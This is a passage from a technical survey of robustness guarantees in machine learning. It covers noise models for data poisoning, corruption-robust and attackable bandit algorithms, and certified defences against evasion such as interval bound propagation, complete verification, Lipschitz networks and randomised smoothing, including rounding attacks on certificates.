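Learning theorists usually avoid the all-or-nothing problem by specifying how the amount of corruption varies. The table shows four models of corruption, applied to 10,000 examples at a rate of 1%. The definitions come from *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Number corrupted | Who picks the examples | What the attacker knows |
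|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate nasty noise | exactly 100 | the attacker | the whole clean sample |
| Nasty noise | random, 100 on average | the attacker | the whole clean sample |
| Malicious noise | random, 100 on average | chance | the examples so far |
| Huber contamination | random, 100 on average | chance | the clean distribution, but not the sample |

Fixed-rate nasty noise corresponds to the hard budget in a worst-case guarantee. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) uses nearly the same model, which limits the share of examples that differ between the clean and corrupted samples. In the other three noise models, the amount of corruption is random but follows the binomial distribution from the independent example above, so a stated rate of 1% also implies how likely much larger amounts are. None of the four models covers the all-or-nothing attacker.

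A learner that handles a fixed rate of corruption can also be made to handle nasty noise by collecting $m$ examples and training on a random $n$ of them. The number of corrupted examples typically exceeds its mean by no more than about $\sqrt{m}$, and a small random subset is unlikely to include any of this excess. Blanc and colleagues prove that this raises the failure probability by at most $n/\sqrt{m} + n/m$. For a training set of 100 examples, the learner must collect about a million to keep this bound near 0.1.

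Letting the attacker pick which examples to corrupt can matter a great deal, depending on which problems the guarantee covers. Blanc and colleagues can convert any efficient algorithm that withstands malicious noise on every distribution into one that withstands nasty noise at the same rate, with somewhat larger error. Under nasty noise the attacker picks the examples and can remove informative ones, but this amounts to changing the distribution, which the algorithm already handles.

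The argument fails if the algorithm only has to work on one known distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the researchers construct, for any chosen fraction, such as a hundredth, a learning task where efficient algorithms can tolerate malicious noise at some rate but can't tolerate nasty noise at that fraction of the rate. These tasks are artificial, and it is an open question which natural tasks behave the same way.

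Markov's inequality applies to the error as well as to the amount of corruption. If the average error is at most 0.1%, the error reaches 10% in at most 1% of runs. With clean data, a learner can reduce the risk of such a large error by training several models on separate pieces of the data and keeping the one that does best on a held-out piece. Blanc and colleagues show that this can fail under nasty noise, because an attacker who sees all the pieces can coordinate the corruption across them. They give a more careful procedure that works.

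### What the guarantees cost and who can check them

Worst-case guarantees are hard to achieve because they must cover the hardest problem in the class. Under malicious or nasty noise, choosing the candidate function that best fits the data would keep the error roughly proportional to the noise rate on any learnable class, but searching every candidate usually takes far too long. The guarantees also assume a limit on how much of the data is corrupted, which is hard to verify. An organisation that collects its own data may know that outsiders supplied at most 100 examples, but someone who downloads the finished data set usually can't tell how many they supplied.

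Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that learning algorithms often need an upper limit on the corruption rate, and explains how to estimate one when the noise is purely random. If each label flips independently with probability $\eta$, below one half, a model with true error $r$ disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

$$\eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,r.$$

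The most accurate model therefore still has the lowest expected disagreement. If some available model is perfect, its disagreement rate is $\eta$, so we can estimate the noise rate from the data. This reasoning fails against an attacker who chooses false labels that a wrong model fits well, because low disagreement then doesn't guarantee that there is little corruption.

Problem-dependent guarantees can be much tighter, but they rely on quantities that have to be measured again for each new data set and learning algorithm. Suya and colleagues calculated their ratios from clean test data and a classifier trained on clean data, and Lu and colleagues' threshold uses the gradient on clean data. A researcher running an experiment has all of these, but a defender who suspects poisoning needs at least a trusted clean sample, because an attacker could distort measurements made on the suspect data.

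An expected-corruption guarantee requires an estimate of the mean corruption, and past audits can make that estimate badly wrong. If each training set is entirely corrupted with probability 1% and otherwise clean, an auditor who inspects 100 independent past sets will find them all clean 37% of the time, and might conclude that the mean is zero. Whether examples are corrupted independently is easier to judge from how the data were collected than from the data themselves. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' image searches, one source supplied several of the results for every class, so an attacker who controlled that source could corrupt them all together.

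## The three kinds of guarantee in bandit problems

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options without knowing how good each one is on average. A website might have $K$ adverts and show one to each visitor, earning a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It only learns how visitors respond to the adverts it shows, so it has to balance showing the advert that has done best so far against trying others that might be better. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".)

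An attacker can poison this feedback. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes bots that repeatedly trigger a competitor's advert without clicking on it, so that the site's algorithm learns to show that advert less often. Theorists have proved worst-case, problem-dependent and expected-corruption guarantees for this setting, so the three can be compared directly.

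### Two bounds without an attacker

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let option $i$ have average reward $\mu_i$, and let $\mu^*$ be the highest average. The *gap* of option $i$ is $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$. If the learner chooses option $i_t$ in round $t$, its *regret* after $T$ rounds is

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{i_t}),$$

the average reward it gave up by not choosing the best option every time. Up to constant factors, good algorithms keep expected regret below

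$$\underbrace{\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}}_{\text{problem-dependent}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sqrt{KT}}_{\text{worst-case}}.$$

The first bound comes from the reward lost while telling options apart. A learner needs about $\log T/\Delta_i^2$ tries of option $i$ to be confident that it is worse than the best one, and each try loses $\Delta_i$ in expected reward. The second bound holds whatever the gaps are. The table compares the two bounds for two options and a million rounds, ignoring constants.

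| Gap | Problem-dependent bound | Worst-case bound | Regret from always choosing the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 138 | 1,414 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,382 | 1,414 | 10,000 |
| 0.003 | 4,605 | 1,414 | 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 13,816 | 1,414 | 1,000 |

With a gap of 0.1, the problem-dependent bound is about ten times smaller than the worst-case one. With a gap of 0.001, it is about 13,800, which is useless because a learner that chose wrongly in every round would lose only 1,000. Small gaps make the options harder to tell apart, but each mistake loses less. Lykouris and colleagues therefore cap each option's contribution at $\Delta_i T$. The worst-case bound is lower than both the problem-dependent bound and this cap only for gaps between about 0.0014 and 0.0098.

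A learner doesn't have to know in advance which bound will be more useful, because Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, give a single algorithm that achieves both. Their theorem includes the constants, so the bounds can be calculated. For two options and a million rounds, it guarantees an expected regret of at most 5,658 in every case, and at most 747 if the gap is 0.1.

### How corruption enters the bounds

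Now let an attacker change the rewards before the learner sees them. If $r_i^t$ is the true reward of option $i$ in round $t$ and $\tilde r_i^t$ is the altered one, the *total corruption* is

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i |\tilde r_i^t - r_i^t|.$$

With $C = 50$, the attacker can turn 50 rewards from 1 to 0, or lower one option's rewards by 0.1 in each of 500 rounds. In the model that Lykouris and colleagues introduced, the attacker sees the true rewards and the learner's past choices but must act before the learner makes its next choice.

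Some standard algorithms fail badly under this kind of attack. *Active arm elimination* tries all the options in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. Because it does this early, an attacker can make it drop the best option by corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to $\log T$. With a gap of 0.1, the learner then loses 0.1 in nearly every remaining round, or close to 100,000 in total.

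Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of this algorithm at different speeds. Each copy plays about half as often as the one before. If $C$ is 50, a copy that plays in one round out of 64 meets less than one unit of corruption on average, so it rarely makes the wrong decision. Whenever a slow copy drops an option, all the faster ones must drop it too. The attacker can still fool the fast copies until the slow one has seen enough, and this delay grows with $C$. Leaving out further logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

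$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{KC + \log T}{\Delta_i}.$$

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, improved this to

$$KC + \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i},$$

again without some logarithmic factors. Their algorithm never drops an option for good. It works in stages of increasing length, and in each stage it uses only the results of the previous one to decide how often to try each option. Corruption in an early, short stage therefore can't mislead it for long. The factor $K$ is a real weakness of this algorithm. An attacker who hides the best option's rewards for one long stage makes all the options look equal, and in the next stage the algorithm tries each of them about $C$ times.

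A learner that is given $C$ can avoid this factor by requiring more evidence before it drops an option. But if it is given only an upper limit on $C$, its bound grows with that limit even when there is no attack. In the two-option example with a gap of 0.1, allowing for 5,000 units of corruption raises the bound from 138 to about 5,138.

Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm chooses at random, with lower probabilities for options that have done badly. Write $S$ for the problem-dependent bound $\sum \log T/\Delta_i$. Their bound under corruption is of order

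$$S + \sqrt{C\,S},$$

and their worst-case bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ doesn't contain $C$ at all, because it holds even if an adversary chooses every reward. The proof of the first bound requires a single best option. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, reports that later work removed this condition, and proves that no algorithm can improve on the square-root dependence by more than a logarithmic factor.

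However, both of Zimmert and Seldin's bounds apply to regret on the corrupted rewards. This regret is the difference between the learner's total reward and what the best single option would have earned after the attacker's changes.

### True and corrupted rewards

Ito shows that regret on true rewards and regret on corrupted rewards differ by at most $2C$. The next table uses this to convert Zimmert and Seldin's bounds to regret on true rewards. The other two bounds have the same order for both kinds of regret. The figures are again for two options, a million rounds, and a gap of 0.1, and they leave out constants and the extra logarithmic factors.

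| Bound | $C=50$, corrupted rewards | $C=50$, true rewards | $C=5{,}000$, corrupted rewards | $C=5{,}000$, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | 1,138 | 1,138 | 100,138 | 100,138 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 238 | 238 | 10,138 | 10,138 |
| Zimmert and Seldin, problem-dependent | 221 | 321 | 969 | 10,969 |
| Zimmert and Seldin, worst-case | 1,414 | 1,514 | 1,414 | 11,414 |

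With $C=5{,}000$, Zimmert and Seldin's problem-dependent bound looks ten times better than that of Gupta and colleagues when regret is measured on corrupted rewards, but it has no advantage on true rewards. Ito's proof suggests why, because its most damaging attack shrinks the gap between the options without removing it. With $C=5{,}000$, an attacker can shrink a gap of 0.1 to about 0.006 for the first 50,000 rounds, which is too small for the learner to detect reliably in that time. If the learner chooses the worse option in half of those rounds, its regret is about 160 on corrupted rewards (about 0.006 per mistake) and 2,500 on true rewards (0.1 per mistake).

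Any algorithm's regret on true rewards has to grow in proportion to $C$. Lykouris and colleagues prove this with two options whose gap is 1. If an attacker makes the options look identical for the first $C$ rounds, the algorithm can only guess between them, so its regret over those rounds averages $C/2$, even if it is given $C$.

With a gap of 0.001, corruption hardly matters when loss is measured on true rewards, because the learner can lose at most 1,000. When loss is measured on corrupted rewards and $C=5{,}000$, the learner could lose up to 11,000, and only the worst-case bound of 1,414 is useful.

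The application determines which kind of regret matters. Gupta and colleagues argue that in click fraud and fake reviews the aim is to do well on genuine rewards. Regret on corrupted rewards is the right measure if the attacker changes what the learner actually receives, for example by sabotaging a machine so that it produces less.

### When only the average corruption is known

Gupta and colleagues treat $C$ as random, and their main bound holds with high probability in terms of the corruption that actually occurs. Because it is linear in $C$, averaging gives an expected-corruption guarantee of order

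$$K\,\mathbb{E}[C] + \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{\log^2 (KT)}{\Delta_i}.$$

Only the mean of the attacker's budget matters, as with the linear error bounds in the previous section. The simplified bound from the table limits average regret to 238 whether the attacker uses a budget of 50 in every run or 5,000 in 1% of runs and zero in the rest.

The square-root bound, by contrast, is 221 on corrupted rewards for the attacker who uses a corruption of 50 in every run. For the attacker who uses 5,000 in 1% of runs, it is 969 in those runs and 138 in the rest, an average of about 147. An attacker with a fixed mean budget therefore raises the average bound most by spreading the corruption evenly across runs.

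The pattern of corruption within a run can also help the learner. If the attacker corrupts each round independently with a fixed probability $\eta$, Gupta and colleagues obtain a bound of order $\eta T + \sum 1/\Delta_i$, up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the mean number of corrupted rounds, no longer multiplied by $K$.

An average can also be good when some runs are bad, even if $C$ is fixed. Zimmert and Seldin bound the expected difference between the learner's reward and that of any one option, so runs in which the learner does better than that option can offset runs in which it does much worse. Their bound is therefore consistent with another result by Lykouris and colleagues, who prove that any algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean rewards can have regret proportional to $C$ with constant probability, even when regret is measured on the corrupted rewards.

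Researchers have extended corruption-robust bounds to many variants of the bandit problem, including those where options share features and those where the learner can only compare options in pairs. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) claims the first such guarantees for cascading bandits, in which the learner shows a ranked list and the user clicks on the first attractive item.

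### Attacks that come with a proof

Proofs can also help the attacker. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* by Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) considers an attacker who sees which option the learner chose and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker tries to make the learner choose a particular inferior option in nearly every round while keeping the total size of the changes small.

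Suppose the attacker knows the true averages, and the target option is 0.1 worse than the only alternative. Each time the learner chooses the better option, the attacker lowers its reward by 0.2, making it appear 0.1 worse than the target. A learner with logarithmic regret will then choose that option only about $\log T/\Delta^2$ times, or roughly 1,400 in a million rounds. The changes add up to about 276, and the learner loses nearly 100,000 in reward. Since the attack relies only on the learner's regret guarantee, it works on every algorithm with that guarantee.

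Attackers don't usually know the true average rewards. Jun and colleagues' attacks on two common algorithms estimate them along the way. *ε-greedy* usually takes the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. *UCB* adds a bonus to the average of each option it has rarely tried and takes the option with the highest total. For both attacks, the total change made to the rewards grows only logarithmically with $T$.

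Their theorem for UCB gives all the constants explicitly. Suppose two options have a gap of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker aims to make the better option look at least 0.1 worse than the target. With probability at least 95%, UCB then chooses the target in all but about 126 of a million rounds, and the attacker's changes add up to no more than about 50.

This is consistent with the table above, in which the learner loses only a few hundred when $C=50$. The robust algorithms in the table choose at random, and their attacker has to act before seeing the choice. To lower the better option's reward by 0.2 whenever they choose it, that attacker would have to lower it in every round, for a total change of 200,000. UCB doesn't choose at random, so an attacker can predict its choice and change only the reward it will receive.

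Randomness doesn't help against an attacker who sees the learner's choice before attacking. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) studies such an attacker in *linear* bandits, where each option has a known list of features $x$ and an average reward $x \cdot \theta$, with the same unknown weights $\theta$ for every option. Its bounds are worst-case, since they don't depend on the gaps. If the learner knows $C$, corruption adds a term of order $C\log T$ for a fixed number of features. If the learner doesn't know $C$, corruption also adds a term of order $C^2$. This term is 2,500 for $C=50$ but 25 million for $C=5{,}000$, which is far more than the learner could lose in a million rounds.

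Bogunovic and colleagues also prove that some penalty of this kind is unavoidable. If an algorithm guarantees regret of at most $R_0$ on clean rewards, with $R_0$ no more than $T/16$, there is a problem in which corruption of $2R_0$ makes its regret proportional to $T$. An algorithm with a stronger guarantee on clean rewards can therefore be misled with less corruption. The attack that used corruption of 276 follows this pattern, since 276 is twice the clean bound of 138.

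Jun and colleagues contrast their attacks with a heuristic that lowers every non-target reward by a constant $A$. They prove that this heuristic succeeds against a learner with logarithmic regret only if $A$ exceeds the largest gap between the target and a better option. If that gap is 0.1, an evaluator who tried $A=0.05$ would see the attack fail and might conclude that the learner was robust, although $A=0.11$ would have worked.

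### What makes a problem attackable

In an ordinary bandit problem, an attacker can make one option look bad without affecting what the learner believes about the others. The options in a linear bandit share their weights, so a false reward for one option changes the estimates for all of them, which can make the attacker's goal impossible.

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, call a problem *attackable* for a given target option if every learner whose average regret per round tends to zero can be steered to it cheaply. The learner must choose the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and the total cost must also be a vanishing share of $T$. They give this example with three options and true weights $\theta = (1,1)$:

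| Option | Features | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $(0,1)$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | $(1,2)$ | 3 |
| $x_3$ | $(-1,2)$ | 1 |

Suppose the attacker wants the learner to choose $x_1$. If the attack works, the learner observes the reward of $x_1$ in nearly every round. The attacker's budget is too small to change most of those rewards, so the learner correctly estimates the second weight as about 1. If its estimate of the first weight is $\alpha$, it predicts a reward of $2+\alpha$ from $x_2$ and $2-\alpha$ from $x_3$. These add up to 4, so for any $\alpha$ at least one of them is 2 or more, which is higher than the reward of 1 from $x_1$. Wang and colleagues prove that LinUCB, a version of UCB for linear bandits, resists every attack with such a limited budget in this case.

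If $x_3$ didn't exist, the attacker could succeed by changing the rewards of $x_2$ to fit false weights of $(-2,1)$, under which $x_1$ still earns 1 but $x_2$ earns 0. In general, a problem is attackable exactly when some false set of weights, within the permitted size, leaves the target's average reward unchanged and gives every other option a strictly lower one. We can check this condition by solving a standard optimisation problem. Ordinary bandits always meet it, because each option in effect has its own weight.

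A problem that is unattackable for one target may be attackable for another. In the same example, false weights of $(-1,0)$ leave the reward of $x_3$ at 1 but lower that of $x_1$ to 0 and that of $x_2$ to −1. By Wang and colleagues' condition, an attacker can therefore steer the learner to $x_3$ with little manipulation. The learner then loses 2 per round, as much as it would by choosing $x_1$.

Reinforcement learning extends the bandit problem to actions that also affect which situations the learner meets later. Ito lists corruption-robust algorithms for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions, and these networks rarely have a regret guarantee. Without one, an attacker can't infer from a theorem that the learner will follow the altered rewards, and has to try the attack to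 find out. A failed attempt doesn't show that the problem is unattackable, because that would require a proof like the one for $x_1$, which rules out every attack that makes only a small total change to the rewards.

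## Certificates against evasion

A certificate against evasion only has to cover the permitted changes to one input, because the model is already trained. *Bound propagation* calculates limits on the network's outputs across all of those changes. *Randomised smoothing* replaces the network's single prediction with a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input, and the proof applies to that vote.

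### Bound propagation

The simplest version is interval bound propagation (IBP). If every pixel may shift by at most $\epsilon$, each has a lowest and a highest possible value. IBP uses these to calculate a lowest and a highest value for every unit in the first layer, then uses those for the second layer, and so on. Take a unit that computes $2a-b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its value can't be below $0.8-0.3=0.5$ or above $1.2-0.1=1.1$. If a ReLU follows, it turns any negative end of the range into zero. For a whole layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, the centres $c$ and half-widths $r$ of the ranges become

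$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs. The whole calculation takes only two forward passes, which is the attraction of IBP according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019).

At the end, each class has a range of possible scores. If the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of every other class, no permitted change can alter the label, and the image is certified. IBP is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false claim, because each range contains every value the unit can take. (This assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't use.)

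The ranges may also contain values that the unit never takes. Consider a network that computes

$$0.5 + \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$$

for $x$ between −1 and 1. The output is always 0.5. But interval arithmetic gives each $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ the range 0 to 1 and ignores the fact that the two are always equal. The lowest result is $0.5+0-1=-0.5$ and the highest is $0.5+1-0=1.5$, so IBP can't certify that the output is positive. If the network simply stores the constant 0.5, IBP certifies it at once.

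The two networks compute the same function, so every attack does equally well against both, and only the proof differs. Numerical analysts call this the *dependency problem*, and it isn't limited to intervals. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) notes that rewriting part of a network can make the analysis strictly more precise without changing what the network computes.

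Tighter methods keep track of how values depend on the input. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and carry the lines through the network, so that some terms cancel. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ lies below $(x+1)/2$ and above $\alpha x$ for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If two separate units compute the two copies of $\mathrm{relu}(x)$, the output is at least

$$0.5 + \alpha x - \frac{x+1}{2} = \left(\alpha - \tfrac12\right)x.$$

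With $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$, the lower bound is −0.5, no better than IBP's. The best choice, $\alpha=\tfrac12$, raises it to 0, which still doesn't prove that the output is positive.

### What complete verification adds

A complete method certifies every true claim of the kind it handles. Most modern complete verifiers use *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose and bounds each case separately. In the example, one split is enough. If $x \ge 0$, both copies of $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ equal $x$ and cancel. If $x \le 0$, both are zero. The output is 0.5 either way.

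A complete verifier that runs to the end either proves a robustness claim or finds an input that breaks it. Its result therefore cannot miss a successful attack that exists, as a heuristic search can.

Verification can be slow because the problem is NP-complete, and each unit that can switch on or off within the perturbation budget may double the number of cases. Evaluators therefore set a time limit and count an image as uncertified if it reaches that limit. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, allowed up to 600 seconds per image. If all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images used the full 600 seconds, the test would take one machine about 69 days.

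De Palma compared two networks with the same seven-layer architecture and a limit of 2 brightness steps per pixel. The first, trained only adversarially, kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified just 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The second, trained partly to make its robustness easier to prove, kept 70.71% under attack and was certified on 64.4%. The first network may well be the more robust of the two. Its low certified figure mostly reflects how hard it is to analyse, and its robust accuracy could be anywhere between about 1% and 73%.

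Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because a formula gives each input's exact distance from the decision boundary, but if that distance is small, the certificate guarantees robustness only to small perturbations.

### Making networks easier to prove

Since provability depends on the weights, training can improve it. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used the IBP bound in the training loss to penalise networks whose worst-case scores are poor under that bound. IBP bounds can be very loose on ordinary networks but become tight on networks trained this way.

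Tighter bounds usually make worse training objectives, even though they are better for verifying the finished network. One proposed explanation is that they make the loss less smooth and therefore harder to minimise. The strongest recent methods mix the IBP loss with an adversarial one:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The loss on attacked images is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the IBP loss is an upper bound. The mixture of the two is neither, but this doesn't affect the certificates, because a separate verifier computes them after training.

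Changing the architecture can also make a network easier to verify. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) replaces some of a network's ReLUs with linear functions, which need no splitting. On CIFAR-100 with a limit of 2 brightness steps, this raised verified accuracy from 1.8% to 25.5%, while accuracy under attack fell from 36.41% to 32.11% and clean accuracy fell by almost 10 points. The network became far easier to verify, but these results don't show that it became harder to attack.

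*Lipschitz-bounded* networks avoid the search altogether. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its scores never move more than $L$ times as far as its input. If the correct class leads by a margin $M$, no change with a Euclidean length below

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the label. With $L=1$ and a margin of 0.7, the certified radius is about 0.49. Computing it takes a single forward pass, provided that $L$ is known.

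Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid $L$, but often one much larger than the true constant. For the network that always outputs 0.5, the true constant is 0, but its two linear layers each have a constant of $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. Designers therefore usually build every layer to have a constant of at most 1 and train the network for large margins. This restricts the choice of model. Standard attention layers in transformers, for instance, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

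### Certified and attacked accuracy in 2026

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports some of the highest certified accuracies so far for ReLU networks. Its method, AD-CERT, trains a student network on attacked images to match the probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives for the clean versions, and adds an IBP loss. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, where "under attack" means under AutoAttack.

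| Network | Pixel limit (of 255 steps) | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT student | 2 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| Its teacher | 2 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| AD-CERT student | 8 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| Its teacher | 8 | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| SortNet | 8 | 54.84 | not given | 40.39 |

Attacks and proofs give close bounds on the students' robust accuracy. At 8 steps, the student's robust accuracy on these images is between 35.84% and 36.69%, so a better attack could lower the measured figure by less than one point. At 2 steps, the bounds are 3.3 points apart.

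The figure of "about 0" for the teachers comes from only ten images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds. De Palma's larger test supports this figure, since the verifier certified none of 500 images for a similar teacher at 8 steps.

SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network, has a certified accuracy of 40.39%. This is higher than the AD-CERT student's 36.69% accuracy under attack, so SortNet is the more robust of the two at this budget. The teacher's accuracy under attack is 41.99%, so these figures don't show whether SortNet is more robust than the teacher.

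The gap between the best certified networks and the best uncertified ones is much larger. Brau and colleagues put the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at about 74%, for a network without a certificate. If that figure refers to the usual limit of 8 steps, it is about 34 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. The gap combines the robustness that designers give up to make a network provable with any part of the 74% that a stronger attack would remove, and nobody knows how large each part is. It doesn't measure how loose the proofs are, because the two figures come from different networks.

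Small differences between certified training methods should be treated with some caution. The student's lead over the best earlier ReLU result at 8 steps is 0.32 points, while De Palma's average over six runs of a rival method has a margin of error of 0.5 points. Results also depend on the chosen settings, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes a search for the best combinations of the two, which often found better ones than the original papers had reported. No method was always best, and recent progress looked smaller than the published comparisons had suggested.

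Rankings also depend on the size and shape of the budget. Two Lipschitz-bounded networks, BRONet-L and AOL Large, have certificates for changes of limited Euclidean length. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) gives the figures for BRONet-L, and *LipNeXt* (2026) gives those for AOL Large.

| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Length 36/255 | Length 72/255 | Length 108/255 |
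|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet-L | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| AOL Large | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |

BRONet-L leads by 6.6 points at the smallest radius and trails by 6.5 at the largest. Its certificates also cover little of the range of changes an attacker can make under a per-pixel limit. When an attacker could shift every pixel by up to 8 steps, BRONet-L's accuracy was 21.0%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and shifting them all by 8 steps makes a change of length $8\sqrt{3072}/255 \approx 1.74$, about 12 times the smallest radius in the table.

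### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's layers. Take any base classifier $f$, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value of an image, and record the label. Repeat this many times and return the most common label. The *smoothed classifier* is this vote in the limit of infinitely many copies:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

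Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the tight form of the guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Suppose $f$ labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability $p$. An attacker who changes the image by a vector of length $r$ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same vector. The certificate must hold for every $f$ with this $p$, so the proof requires finding the one whose probability of answering "cat" falls the most after the shift.

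The votes most at risk are those in places that the shifted cloud rarely reaches. The worst $f$ therefore says "cat" everywhere on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and nowhere on the other side. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.) Along the direction of the shift, the noise is an ordinary bell curve. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, the boundary must be at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original image. The shift brings the centre of the cloud $r$ closer to it, and the probability of "cat" falls to

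$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which gives the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For noise with standard deviation 0.5 and a top-class probability $p$ of 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and the certified radius $R$ is about 0.64. Some base classifier with the same $p$ fails just beyond this distance, so $p$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

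In practice, we have to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the certificate is probabilistic. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies are labelled "cat", we can say with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is above about 0.87, and the radius drops from 0.64 to about 0.55. Even if every copy gets the same label, the number of copies limits the radius we can certify. At this noise level, the limit is 0.75 with 100 copies and 1.91 with 100,000. At 99.9% confidence, sampling error alone could produce up to ten false certificates on average in a test of 10,000 images.

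The certificate applies only to the vote $g$. A change much smaller than 0.64 may still fool the base classifier $f$, so anyone who deploys $f$ without the vote has no guarantee. The vote also requires many forward passes for each prediction.

The proof uses no property of $f$ except $p$. It applies equally to a convolutional network, a transformer or a defence that masks its gradients, but the radius has to be measured again for each model. At the same noise level, a classifier with $p=0.99$ gets a radius of 1.16 and one with $p=0.6$ gets 0.13. Classifiers that cope badly with noise get small radii or none, and increasing the noise doesn't necessarily help, because it raises $\sigma$ but usually lowers $p$. (A similar vote over models trained on different data can certify against poisoning.)

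Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence had been shown to work on a dataset of that scale. The radius is a Euclidean length, and on a 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size for ImageNet, a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over all the colour values moves each by only a third of a brightness step. A later section explains why high dimension causes this difficulty.

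A certificate from either family also shows only that a label is stable, and the label may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses certificates for wrong labels to measure an attack's strength. The measure is the radius around the altered image within which the smoothed classifier provably keeps giving the wrong label.

### When rounding breaks the proof

These proofs all assume real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of nearly every operation. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for images that changed a model's label despite lying within the certified radius. They moved each image towards the decision boundary, almost exactly as far as the certificate allowed, and tried many neighbouring floating-point values.

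A search found 9,671 images that fooled a small network with 100 hidden units, and a verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified the network as robust at 1,531 of the corresponding distances. The verifier β-CROWN made 53 such errors in 2,078 cases on a network with a single hidden unit. The search also succeeded against randomised smoothing on up to 21.11% of images, although sampling error should have accounted for only 0.1%.

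Some of these violations arise from rounding in the measured size of the attack, and the true change may lie just outside the certified radius. For linear classifiers, Jin and colleagues ran a stricter test that counted an attack only if an upper limit on its true size was within the radius. On handwritten digits, the highest success rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. The remaining successes still refute a certificate that is supposed to be exact, but the drop suggests that many violations involve tiny distances.

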